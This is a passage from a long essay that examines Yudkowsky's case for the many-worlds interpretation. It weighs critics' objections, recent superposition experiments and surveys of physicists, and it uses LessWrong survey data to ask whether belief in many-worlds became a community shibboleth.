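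This seems right, and it reduces the dilemma to the complaint that scientists judge simplicity by intuition when they should measure it. But if simplicity is measured by program length, the result depends on the programming language, and although Yudkowsky says you could write out both theories and count the lines, he doesn't do so. Not all Bayesians reach his answer, either. Another commenter said the most radical Bayesians they knew were the physicists Caves, Fuchs and Schack, who developed the ideas behind QBism and all reject many-worlds.

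Many-worlds is also an awkward example. For science and Bayes to disagree, two theories must make the same predictions while one of them needs a longer program. GRW needs a longer program, but it makes different predictions, so experiments can test it in the ordinary way. Collapse as a calculating shortcut makes the same predictions, but it can run on the same program. Pilot-wave theory fits best, at least for slow particles, because it adds to the wavefunction and predicts nothing new. Most physicists have rejected it without using Solomonoff induction.

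### A best guess or a near certainty

When hypotheses are judged by program length, a small difference in length turns a best guess into a near certainty. A difference of twenty bits, less than three letters of ordinary text, gives odds of a million to one in favor of the shorter program. But those odds assume that program length is the right measure and that someone has applied it correctly.

In a 2013 LessWrong discussion about how far to trust expert opinion, a reader told Yudkowsky that to be more than 99 per cent sure, you must believe that your way of reasoning would be sound in at least 99 out of 100 similar disputes, including ones where very able people disagree. The reader thought 80 to 90 per cent was reasonable. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument from program length is unsound, and many-worlds has even odds in that case, the overall probability of many-worlds is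 at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 per cent, no matter how many bits the argument adds in its favour.

Yudkowsky would not accept such a limit. He gave collapse about the same probability as God, and all single-world theories together less than 1 per cent. When a reader objected that pilot-wave theory has no collapse, he replied that collapse had been a terrible idea from the start and that you shouldn't expect to rescue a terrible idea by finding a better version of it. That is a fair warning about theories invented to save a conclusion, but it doesn't resolve another reader's doubt about how anyone could be 99 per cent sure that "one world or many" was even the right question while so much fundamental physics remains unknown.

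Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, raises a similar doubt about the physics in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012). He calls many-worlds the "obvious, straightforward" reading of quantum mechanics for anyone who applies the theory to the whole universe and assumes that no later discovery will change it. He was answering supporters such as David Deutsch, who compare doubters to the people who kept the earth at the center of the universe, and he thinks the comparison fails in two ways.

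One is that the inference to many worlds is "brittle". Physicists know roughly what would rule out the other worlds, whereas it is hard to imagine any discovery that would put the earth back at the center. Either a real collapse process or a fundamentally irreversible form of decoherence would rule them out. Gravity is the obvious place to look, since nobody has fully reconciled it with quantum mechanics. Aaronson describes a proposed experiment to put a mirror into a superposition of two slightly different gravitational fields. He expected it to confirm quantum mechanics, but if the interference failed to appear, that could rule out the other worlds.

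His other reason concerns the charge that believing in one world is parochial. The earth looks unimportant to anyone who imagines looking down from a spaceship high above the solar system, but no spaceship can leave the wavefunction, so it isn't clear whose viewpoint makes our branch look unimportant. This reason is weaker, because a belief can be parochial even if nobody can see past it. One of his readers also suggested a way to get an outside view, by simulating a small quantum world on a computer.

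Aaronson had bet $100,000 that the laws of physics allow large quantum computers, so he was willing to extend quantum mechanics a long way. But he gave odds of roughly 50/50 that it extends to everyday objects and the gravity of the entire universe. Many-worlds needs the theory to reach that far, so on those odds it can't be much more than 50 per cent likely. It could still be the best guess, because the remaining probability is split between its rivals and theories nobody has thought of yet. In a later post, *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, he accepts the label "Many-Worlder" only in the sense that Everett's picture helps most of his students, and leaves open whether the other branches are real.

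Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made the first of these points against Yudkowsky directly. He argued that heliocentrism would survive even if we were completely wrong about physics, because we can observe the solar system. The case for other worlds rests on the laws of physics, so it might not survive a deep error in them. Yudkowsky acknowledged a gap of this kind in passing in *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, where he wrote that the laws he was extending from photons and atoms to people work "so long as you don't ask about gravity".

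In an online discussion of Christiano's point, one of these critics called Yudkowsky's writing on the subject obnoxious but thought 99 per cent was a defensible estimate for many-worlds, though they preferred a somewhat lower one.

### Seven thousand atoms in two places

Experiments can test part of what Aaronson doubts. As of 2026, the heaviest objects shown to interfere with themselves are clumps of sodium, each with more than 7,000 atoms and a mass above 170,000 daltons (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ grams). Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) did the experiment at the University of Vienna and describe it in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. The clumps are about 8 nanometers wide, and Scientific American's *Largest-ever 'superposition' supersizes Schrödinger's cat* reports that their superposed locations were 133 nanometers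 apart.

The team sent a beam of clumps through three gratings made of ultraviolet laser light, each about a meter from the next. The bright stripes of the first grating knocked electrons off the clumps that hit them, removing those clumps from the beam. The dark stripes therefore acted as slits, and each clump that got through spread out as a wave. The second grating altered the wave, and the third served as a movable mask. As the team slid the mask sideways, the number of clumps getting through rose and fell.

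Small solid balls could produce a striped pattern too, as a kind of shadow. To rule this out, the team varied the laser power of the second grating and measured how the contrast of the stripes changed. The results matched the quantum prediction and not the classical one. Clumps of 400,000 to a million daltons gave even stronger stripes, but those stripes can't show which prediction is right, because the two are the same at that mass in this apparatus.

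Mass is only one measure of a superposition's size. Another group put a vibrating crystal with an effective mass of 16 micrograms into a superposition. The crystal was more than fifty trillion times heavier than a sodium clump, but its two states were only about 10⁻¹⁸ meters apart, far less than the width of a proton. Yadin and Fadel (2026), in *Macroscopic quantum coherence and entanglement in mechanical systems*, argue that physicists must define "macroscopic" before they can judge how well an experiment tests the limits of quantum theory. The Vienna group ranks experiments by how strongly they rule out changes to the Schrödinger equation. A single electron would have to stay in superposition for 80 million years to match the group's result, according to the University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity*.

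Each success rules out some collapse theories, or at least some values of their constants. Pedalino and colleagues use Bayesian updating to work out which values, so they did not have to choose between science and Bayes. Collapse could still happen at a larger scale, as Huve Erett would say, and a four-kilogram cat is about 10²² times heavier than a sodium clump. A failure that ordinary decoherence could not explain would be strong evidence against many-worlds. But repeated successes cannot prove it, because pilot-wave theory and QBism predict the same stripes.

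### What physicists say they believe

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that many-worlds might already be the majority view, "or not". It was not the majority view then and is not now. For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, the journal *Nature* emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on the subject, and also invited people at a centenary meeting to take part. Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* puts the number of replies at 1,101, or 7 per cent. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of *Nature*'s article, reports that the Copenhagen interpretation, the textbook approach that descends from Bohr and Heisenberg, came first with 36 per cent. Views on which the theory describes only our knowledge got 17 per cent, many-worlds 15, pilot-wave theory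 7 and spontaneous collapse 4.

With so few replies, people who care about the question were probably overrepresented. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open online poll of 1,675 people, mostly readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. Copenhagen got 35.7 per cent. Many-worlds got 11 per cent, behind both "no opinion" and "other". The *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) also found 11 per cent support for many-worlds among 81 respondents at a 2024 conference on black holes, a third of whom had no opinion. Excluding respondents with no opinion raises the figure to 17 per cent, close to *Nature*'s.

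Earlier polls were smaller. Many-worlds got 17 per cent at a 1997 workshop (about eight people) and 18 per cent at a 2011 conference (about six). *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) describes a 2016 poll of 149 physicists of all specialties, in which only 6 per cent favoured many-worlds.

"Copenhagen" covers more than one belief. Among its supporters in the *Nature* survey, 63 per cent thought the wavefunction was only information about what a measurement might find, and 29 per cent thought it was real. Only the second group could believe in the kind of collapse that Huve Erett proposed. They make up about 10 per cent of everyone surveyed, or about 14 per cent with the supporters of spontaneous collapse included. So about as many physicists hold the view that Yudkowsky attacked hardest as agree with him.

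Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favorite interpretation was correct, and the rest called it adequate or merely useful. In the Physics Forums thread *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, DrChinese reads *Nature*'s chart as showing that 3 per cent of all respondents both favored many-worlds and were confident in it, which would be about one in five of its supporters. Three-quarters of respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics eventually, though most thought parts of it would survive. That expectation fits Aaronson's and Christiano's caution much better than Yudkowsky's 99 per cent.

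### Which experts count

Many physicists have never needed to choose an interpretation. In the *Nature* survey, almost half of the experimenters favored Copenhagen, compared with a third of the theorists and 20 per cent of people who had done research on the philosophy or foundations of quantum mechanics. If the specialists are the experts who matter, Yudkowsky had good reason to reject the textbook view. But the specialists don't agree on a replacement, so an outsider who picks many-worlds is siding with one group of experts against several others.

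David Wallace makes that group's case without asking anyone to give up scientific method. *The minimalism of many worlds* (Wallace 2025) contrasts two ways of using quantum mechanics. The "lab view" treats it as a theory of what experimenters observe and takes measurement for granted. The "decoherent view" applies the same equations to everything, including the measuring devices, and many-worlds is this view taken literally. Wallace grants that the lab view may still dominate in quantum information, but he argues that physicists in other fields now mostly use the decoherent view, because modern detectors rely on quantum effects and cosmologists study a universe with no laboratory outside it.

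Wallace concedes that it is hard to say what probability means when every outcome occurs, but he thinks physicists can use the theory without settling that. He judges many-worlds by how much it explains and how widely it applies, standards that scientists already use. He also mentions a test of whether observation causes a physical collapse, which Deutsch proposed some 45 years ago, though *The Dilemma* relies on there being no such test. Researchers would run a simulated observer on a quantum computer, let it make a measurement, and then bring its branches back together. If the branches interfered, that would be evidence against collapse caused by observation.

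In the 2013 discussion, a reader asked Yudkowsky why his argument could persuade ordinary people but not elite physicists, and suggested that the most likely explanation was a flaw only the physicists could see. Yudkowsky answered that similar arguments had persuaded many elite physicists before he wrote them up, and asked why nobody could talk those physicists out of it. The reader replied that the arguments had been available to everyone and had won over only a minority. Both had a point. An outsider can accept many-worlds without making an obvious blunder, since some elite physicists accept it too, but the fact that the arguments persuaded only a minority is a reason to doubt that they are decisive.

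Yudkowsky's better defense is that physicists aren't experts in weighing theories that make the same predictions. That is a job for philosophers, who are just as divided. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including one on quantum mechanics. A blog post, *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*, reports their answers to that question: 24 per cent were agnostic, 22 per cent favored hidden variables (the family that includes pilot-wave theory), 19 per cent many-worlds, 17 per cent collapse and 13 per cent a view based on knowledge. Most of these philosophers don't specialize in physics, so the figures are only a rough guide.

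Someone in the 2013 discussion suggested paying a leading physicist to read the Sequence and write a detailed reply. Yudkowsky expected Deutsch to say that it was all basically correct, and anyone who already disagreed to offer "awful amateur epistemology delivered with great confidence". If he discounts dissent in advance, it's hard to see how any expert could change his mind. He did name Scott Aaronson, who had followed the posts as they came out, as someone he would expect to notice mathematical errors. Aaronson had published his 50/50 odds the year before.

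## How belief in many-worlds became a sign of belonging

In the Book of Judges, soldiers guarding the fords of the Jordan made each traveler say the word "shibboleth", because their enemies could not pronounce its first sound. The word now means any belief or phrase that shows who belongs to a group, whether or not it is true. A belief that almost everyone holds, such as that the earth is round, can't show that someone belongs to LessWrong. A shibboleth also differs from a test of skill. Solving the Schrödinger equation for a hydrogen atom shows that someone has learned some physics, but not where they learned it.

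If belief in many-worlds is a sign of belonging on LessWrong, it should be much more common there than among similar people elsewhere. It should rise with involvement in the community rather than with knowledge of physics, and people who reject many-worlds should lose standing. Yudkowsky, though, intended many-worlds as a test of reasoning skill.

### A test for people

In 2009 Yudkowsky proposed judging people by their unusual opinions. He guessed that contrarian beliefs tend to go together, so that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He hoped to find a smaller group of contrarians who are usually right, which he called the "correct contrarian cluster". To find them, he suggested picking a few disputed questions with clear answers, seeing who gets them right, and paying attention to what else those people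 believe. He could think of only three questions that were clear enough: whether God exists, whether many-worlds is true, and whether there could be "zombies", beings physically identical to us but without consciousness.

Yudkowsky admitted that believing in many-worlds proves little by itself. One person might have worked through the physics and the probability theory, while another just likes the idea of a world where Jesus is Batman. So he imagined polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of questions. If those who passed all three tests were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion. He also suggested asking a thousand economists about many-worlds, to see whether those who firmly believed in it made different economic forecasts.

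A test like this works only if people reach the answer on their own. Suppose 60 per cent of careful thinkers accept many-worlds and 20 per cent of everyone else does (the numbers are invented). Learning that someone accepts it then triples the odds that they are a careful thinker. If the others read a popular blog that gives them the answer, and their figure rises to 50 per cent, learning this raises the odds by only a fifth. Yudkowsky had published his answer at great length the year before, so agreement among his own readers might show only that they had read him.

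Yudkowsky said that he mostly relied on examining people's arguments. He also thought that someone who shared the cluster's other beliefs but rejected many-worlds would be worth consulting on neglected topics. But Mitchell Porter, who had met many dogmatic believers in many-worlds, thought Yudkowsky was the first to use the belief to rank people's rationality.

### The air of satisfaction

Yudkowsky had recently discussed many-worlds with Scott Aaronson in a video dialogue. Aaronson said he was uncomfortable with "the air of satisfaction that often comes with" many-worlds, not with the interpretation itself. Yudkowsky wondered whether Aaronson had just conceded the argument, then checked and found that he hadn't. To Yudkowsky, Aaronson still sounded like someone who doesn't object to atheism but can't stand atheists.

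He built a general theory on this remark. He argued that the first people to support a strange but correct idea are those who care least about fitting in. They tend to be brash and often hold other strange ideas. The idea therefore gets a bad reputation, and more cautious people avoid it because they don't want to be associated with its supporters, a situation he called a catch-22.

This is a plausible account of how a belief becomes a sign of belonging. It is less convincing as an explanation of Aaronson's doubts, which also rested on physics. It also gives believers an excuse to attribute any critic's reluctance to concern about status.

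Readers raised other objections. One argued that most smug contrarians hold many contrarian beliefs and are probably right far too rarely, on average, to justify their smugness. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had few academic credentials and so had something to gain from upsetting the people who did. Paul Christiano thought many-worlds much simpler than collapse, but he rejected the comparison with atheism. He guessed that adding God to a theory takes billions or trillions of extra bits, far more than adding collapse does. He also thought that if large superpositions broke the usual rules, some form of collapse would be a natural next guess, whereas evidence that someone had designed life on earth would still leave the Christian God very unlikely.

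### What the surveys show

LessWrong users have surveyed the community since 2009, and the blogger Scott Alexander ran most of the early surveys. Respondents give the probability, in per cent, that many-worlds is true.

| Year | Respondents | Mean | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 55.7 | 65 | not given |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 56.5 | 65 | 30 to 80 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 51.6 | 55 | 25 to 80 |
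| 2014 | 1,503 | 47.6 | 50 | 20 to 75 |
| 2022 | 186 | 49.0 | 50 | 20 to 80 |
| 2023 | 558 | 50.1 | 50 | 20 to 80 |

Not everyone answered this question. In 2014, 1,261 people did, and their answers varied widely. *2014 Survey Results* gives a standard deviation of 30.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people who gave middling answers may have had no opinion, and at least one respondent admitted to entering 0 for questions they felt unable to judge.

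Even if rationalists are expected to believe in many-worlds, most survey respondents have not been firmly convinced of it. They agreed much more closely about God. In *2011 Survey Results*, at least half of the respondents put the probability of God at zero after rounding, and three-quarters put it at 1 per cent or less. On many-worlds, a quarter of the same people answered 30 per cent or less and another quarter answered 80 per cent or more. A reader who reanalyzed the 2012 data saw two peaks, with skeptics near 10 per cent and believers in the 70s. In 2023 only about 15 per cent of respondents gave many-worlds a probability of 90 per cent or higher, so few can have shared Yudkowsky's 99 per cent.

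Belief in many-worlds seems to be more common among LessWrong respondents than among physicists, 15 per cent of whom chose it in *Nature*'s survey. The physicists were picking a favorite, while the LessWrong respondents were giving a probability, and a physicist who prefers Copenhagen might still give many-worlds a 30 per cent chance. But in every survey in the table from 2011 on, at least a quarter of those who answered put many-worlds at 75 per cent or higher. The fairest comparison would be with people of the same age and occupation who had never heard of LessWrong. In 2014 about a third of respondents worked or studied in practical computing and only 4 per cent in physics, and programmers who read popular science may like many-worlds anyway.

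The link with involvement is clearer. *Survey Results*, the 2009 survey write-up, reports that people who had been in the community longer and had read more of Yudkowsky's and Hanson's posts were more likely to believe in many-worlds. It suggests that newcomers who don't believe in it but care about the question might go back and read the posts. The correlation was one of a couple of hundred tried, some of which would look significant by chance, but it held up. In 2011 a commenter combined karma (the site's points for well-received posts and comments), time in the community and how much of Yudkowsky's collected posts people had read, and found that among 822 respondents, those with stronger ties gave many-worlds a higher probability. The link with time in the community appeared again in 2012.

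Knowledge of physics made much less difference. In the 2012 survey, 175 people said they could solve the Schrödinger equation for a hydrogen atom. Their mean probability for many-worlds was 54.3 per cent, against 51.3 for those who couldn't. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. Some readers doubted that the survey question measured the right thing, since solving the equation teaches you little about what it means.

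A shibboleth would produce this pattern, but so would a group of people who had read an argument and found it persuasive. People who disliked the argument may also have left. One commenter suggested that the surveys measure how much each person's belief had changed since they found LessWrong. Another described an experiment that would settle more, in which Yudkowsky would falsely announce that he had stopped believing in many-worlds, the survey would run soon after, and he would then retract the announcement. The commenter conceded that this would damage Yudkowsky's credibility.

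Survey results over time are weak evidence against the idea that reading Yudkowsky reliably made people believe in many-worlds. The share of respondents who said they had read all or nearly all of his collected posts rose from 23 per cent in 2011 to 38 per cent in 2023. If reading him reliably produced believers, the mean probability respondents assigned to many-worlds should also have risen, but it fell by about six points. The evidence is weak because different people answered each year and the later samples are small.

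The surveys also offer a rough look at Yudkowsky's proposed cluster. *2014 Survey Results* reports an "Agrees with the Sequences Factor" in that year's data, because the same people tended to accept many-worlds, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and the mission of MIRI, Yudkowsky's AI research institute. The tendency was weak. The correlation between many-worlds and support for MIRI's mission was 0.26, so either opinion accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. Many-worlds and belief in God, two of his three test questions, had a correlation of only −0.14, though the small number of respondents who believed in God limited how strong it could be. These correlations don't show whether the cluster is *correct*, which would take questions with known answers.

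### "Everett branches" in everyday talk

A LessWrong user who wrote about many-worlds at Inkhaven, a blogging residency that first ran in late 2025, begins by saying that rationalists broadly accept it, largely because of Yudkowsky's arguments. The surveys suggest that they are split about evenly. The mismatch is probably partly because people in the community talk about "Everett branches" when they mean ordinary uncertainty, as in "in most Everett branches I would have missed that train". Someone who gives many-worlds a 30 per cent chance can use the phrase as easily as a believer can, so using it is better evidence of what a person has read than of whether they accept many-worlds.

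The phrase is often wrong if taken literally. You may be unsure whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd, but the digit is the same in every branch. A coin may also land the same way in nearly all the branches that split off after it leaves your hand, because tiny quantum differences have little time to grow.

The Inkhaven writer objects that picturing many worlds helps just as much with classical probability. If you toss two coins, there are four possible worlds, one of which has heads followed by tails. That is easier to think about than a long run of trials, yet nobody concludes that four worlds exist. The writer sees no clear reason to treat the quantum case differently, since an observer can't predict the result exactly in either case. But the quantum case does differ, because a photon's two paths can cancel out, as they do at detector E, while the two ways a coin might land never do.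 The writer admits leaving the arguments specific to quantum mechanics for a later post.

The post also raises an ethical problem. If the number of people grows every time the world branches, then either the moral worth of the universe increases so fast that the past hardly matters, or each person must count for less and less. Yudkowsky seems to prefer the second option, since he has remarked that many-worlds makes average utilitarianism (judging a world by average rather than total well-being) a lot more appealing. The writer finds this odd because nobody feels their own worth shrinking. It is less odd for someone who already weights branches by the Born rule, since those weights always add up to 1, however often the world splits, and nobody would expect to feel their own weight.

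The post is more persuasive about psychology. A picture that makes probability easier to think about will come to seem true with use, and people who rely on it every day may become more confident in the physics than the evidence warrants.

### Dissent and the charge of a cult

Critics of many-worlds seem to have faced little penalty on LessWrong. Porter kept posting objections for years. A researcher in quantum optics said without embarrassment that he had never read the quantum posts, because he dealt with the subject every day. Another trained physicist wrote there that people like him tended to be highly skeptical of Yudkowsky's claim.

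One commenter argued that the community's tribal marker, if it has one, is the habit of choosing an interpretation for its simplicity, rather than belief in many-worlds. Someone who defended Rovelli's relational view on those grounds would be just as recognizable as a member. This fits the surveys better than the idea that members must believe in many-worlds. It also explains why Porter, who argued about program length and hidden assumptions, could disagree so persistently and still sound like a member.

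Dissenters had to put up with Yudkowsky's tone. He wrote that collapse deserved the same uncompromising rejection as Jehovah, and that physicists who mocked many-worlds were not to be trusted. People who valued his opinion had some reason to keep quiet. It is impossible to say how many did, but the surveys collected answers from people who never posted, and these show plenty of doubt.

To some outsiders, the LessWrong community looked like a cult with its own physics. Yudkowsky responded to this in a LessWrong discussion in 2012. He said that people kept reinventing a straw version of the site in which many-worlds was his "personal crackpot interpretation", and that this was disrespectful to Everett and the physicists who developed the idea. He added that, by some polls, most theoretical physicists already believed it. He described his own contribution as explaining the issue to non-physicists,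 setting out the probability errors in some criticisms, and dropping the polite understatement that physicists use to avoid offending their colleagues.

Yudkowsky was right that he had not invented many-worlds, but the polls were a poor defense. Porter traced the best-known figure, 58 per cent, to a book by the physicist Frank Tipler, whose source was an unpublished survey from 1991. Tipler counted Murray Gell-Mann and Steven Weinberg among the believers, but Porter noted that Gell-Mann's latest paper described a single history and Weinberg's discussed collapse as a physical process. Another reader reported that David Deutsch, a leading supporter, put the share at under 10 per cent even among people who work on the foundations of quantum theory.

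A third reader then asked whether many physicists thought no other interpretation was worth considering, even if many did lean towards some version of many-worlds. Yudkowsky agreed that this view was rare. He thought a physicist who also understood probability theory ought to hold it, but that few physicists had both kinds of expertise. So he had taken the physics from others, but was unusually sure that many-worlds was right.

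Members can joke about the charge that LessWrong is a cult. *2022 Survey Results* reports that when people were asked to say honestly whether it was one, 10 per cent of the 169 who answered said yes, 27 per cent maybe and 63 per cent no. The survey also asked whether a stranger in a hooded robe had ever offered to share the secrets of the universe, so the result is probably better evidence of the respondents' sense of humor than of whether LessWrong is a cult.

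### What the Sequence says about its author

Some critics treat the Sequence mainly as evidence about Yudkowsky's judgment. One reader worried when Yudkowsky kept raising many-worlds in conversations about other things, which is a habit of cranks. In the 2012 discussion, a critic quoted a line calling many-worlds obviously true and "a proposition far simpler than the argument for supporting SIAI", the former name of MIRI. The critic asked how rational it was to think you had proved most physicists wrong and then never take the proof to a physicist. Because the quoted line compares the two subjects, readers have some reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence about the dangers of AI if he is too sure of many-worlds.

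Yudkowsky replied that plenty of physicists had read the posts as they appeared, and named Aaronson. Another reader pointed out that Aaronson is a computer scientist. Yudkowsky was proud that no physicist had objected to the mathematics. He knew some readers disputed the phase change at his half-silvered mirrors, but thought checking it and redrawing the diagrams would take too long for such a small point. He offered to accept a corrected version if Aaronson or another trusted physicist approved it. The phase hardly matters, but a physicist checking it would probably also have caught the missing factor of 1/√2.

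Porter defended Yudkowsky on one point, arguing that physicists could not refute the case for many-worlds by finding an error in the calculations, because many of them would give much the same argument. So the mistakes in the opening posts are weaker evidence about his choice of interpretation than about how carefully he checks things he considers minor.

Another LessWrong user asked why Yudkowsky took such a strong position. Most of his other beliefs, such as that minds are a kind of computation, did not depend on many-worlds, and his certainty about it made it easy for people to dismiss his work as pseudoscience. Yudkowsky's own test helps explain this dismissal. He had proposed using a person's view of many-worlds to decide whether their other unusual opinions deserved attention, and his critics were applying the same method to him. The method has the same weakness when they use it, because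 one unresolved question in physics can't show how often he is right. His arguments about AI have to be judged separately. His 99 per cent certainty is still fair evidence of how he handles confidence, because his argument didn't justify a figure that high, even if many-worlds turns out to be true.
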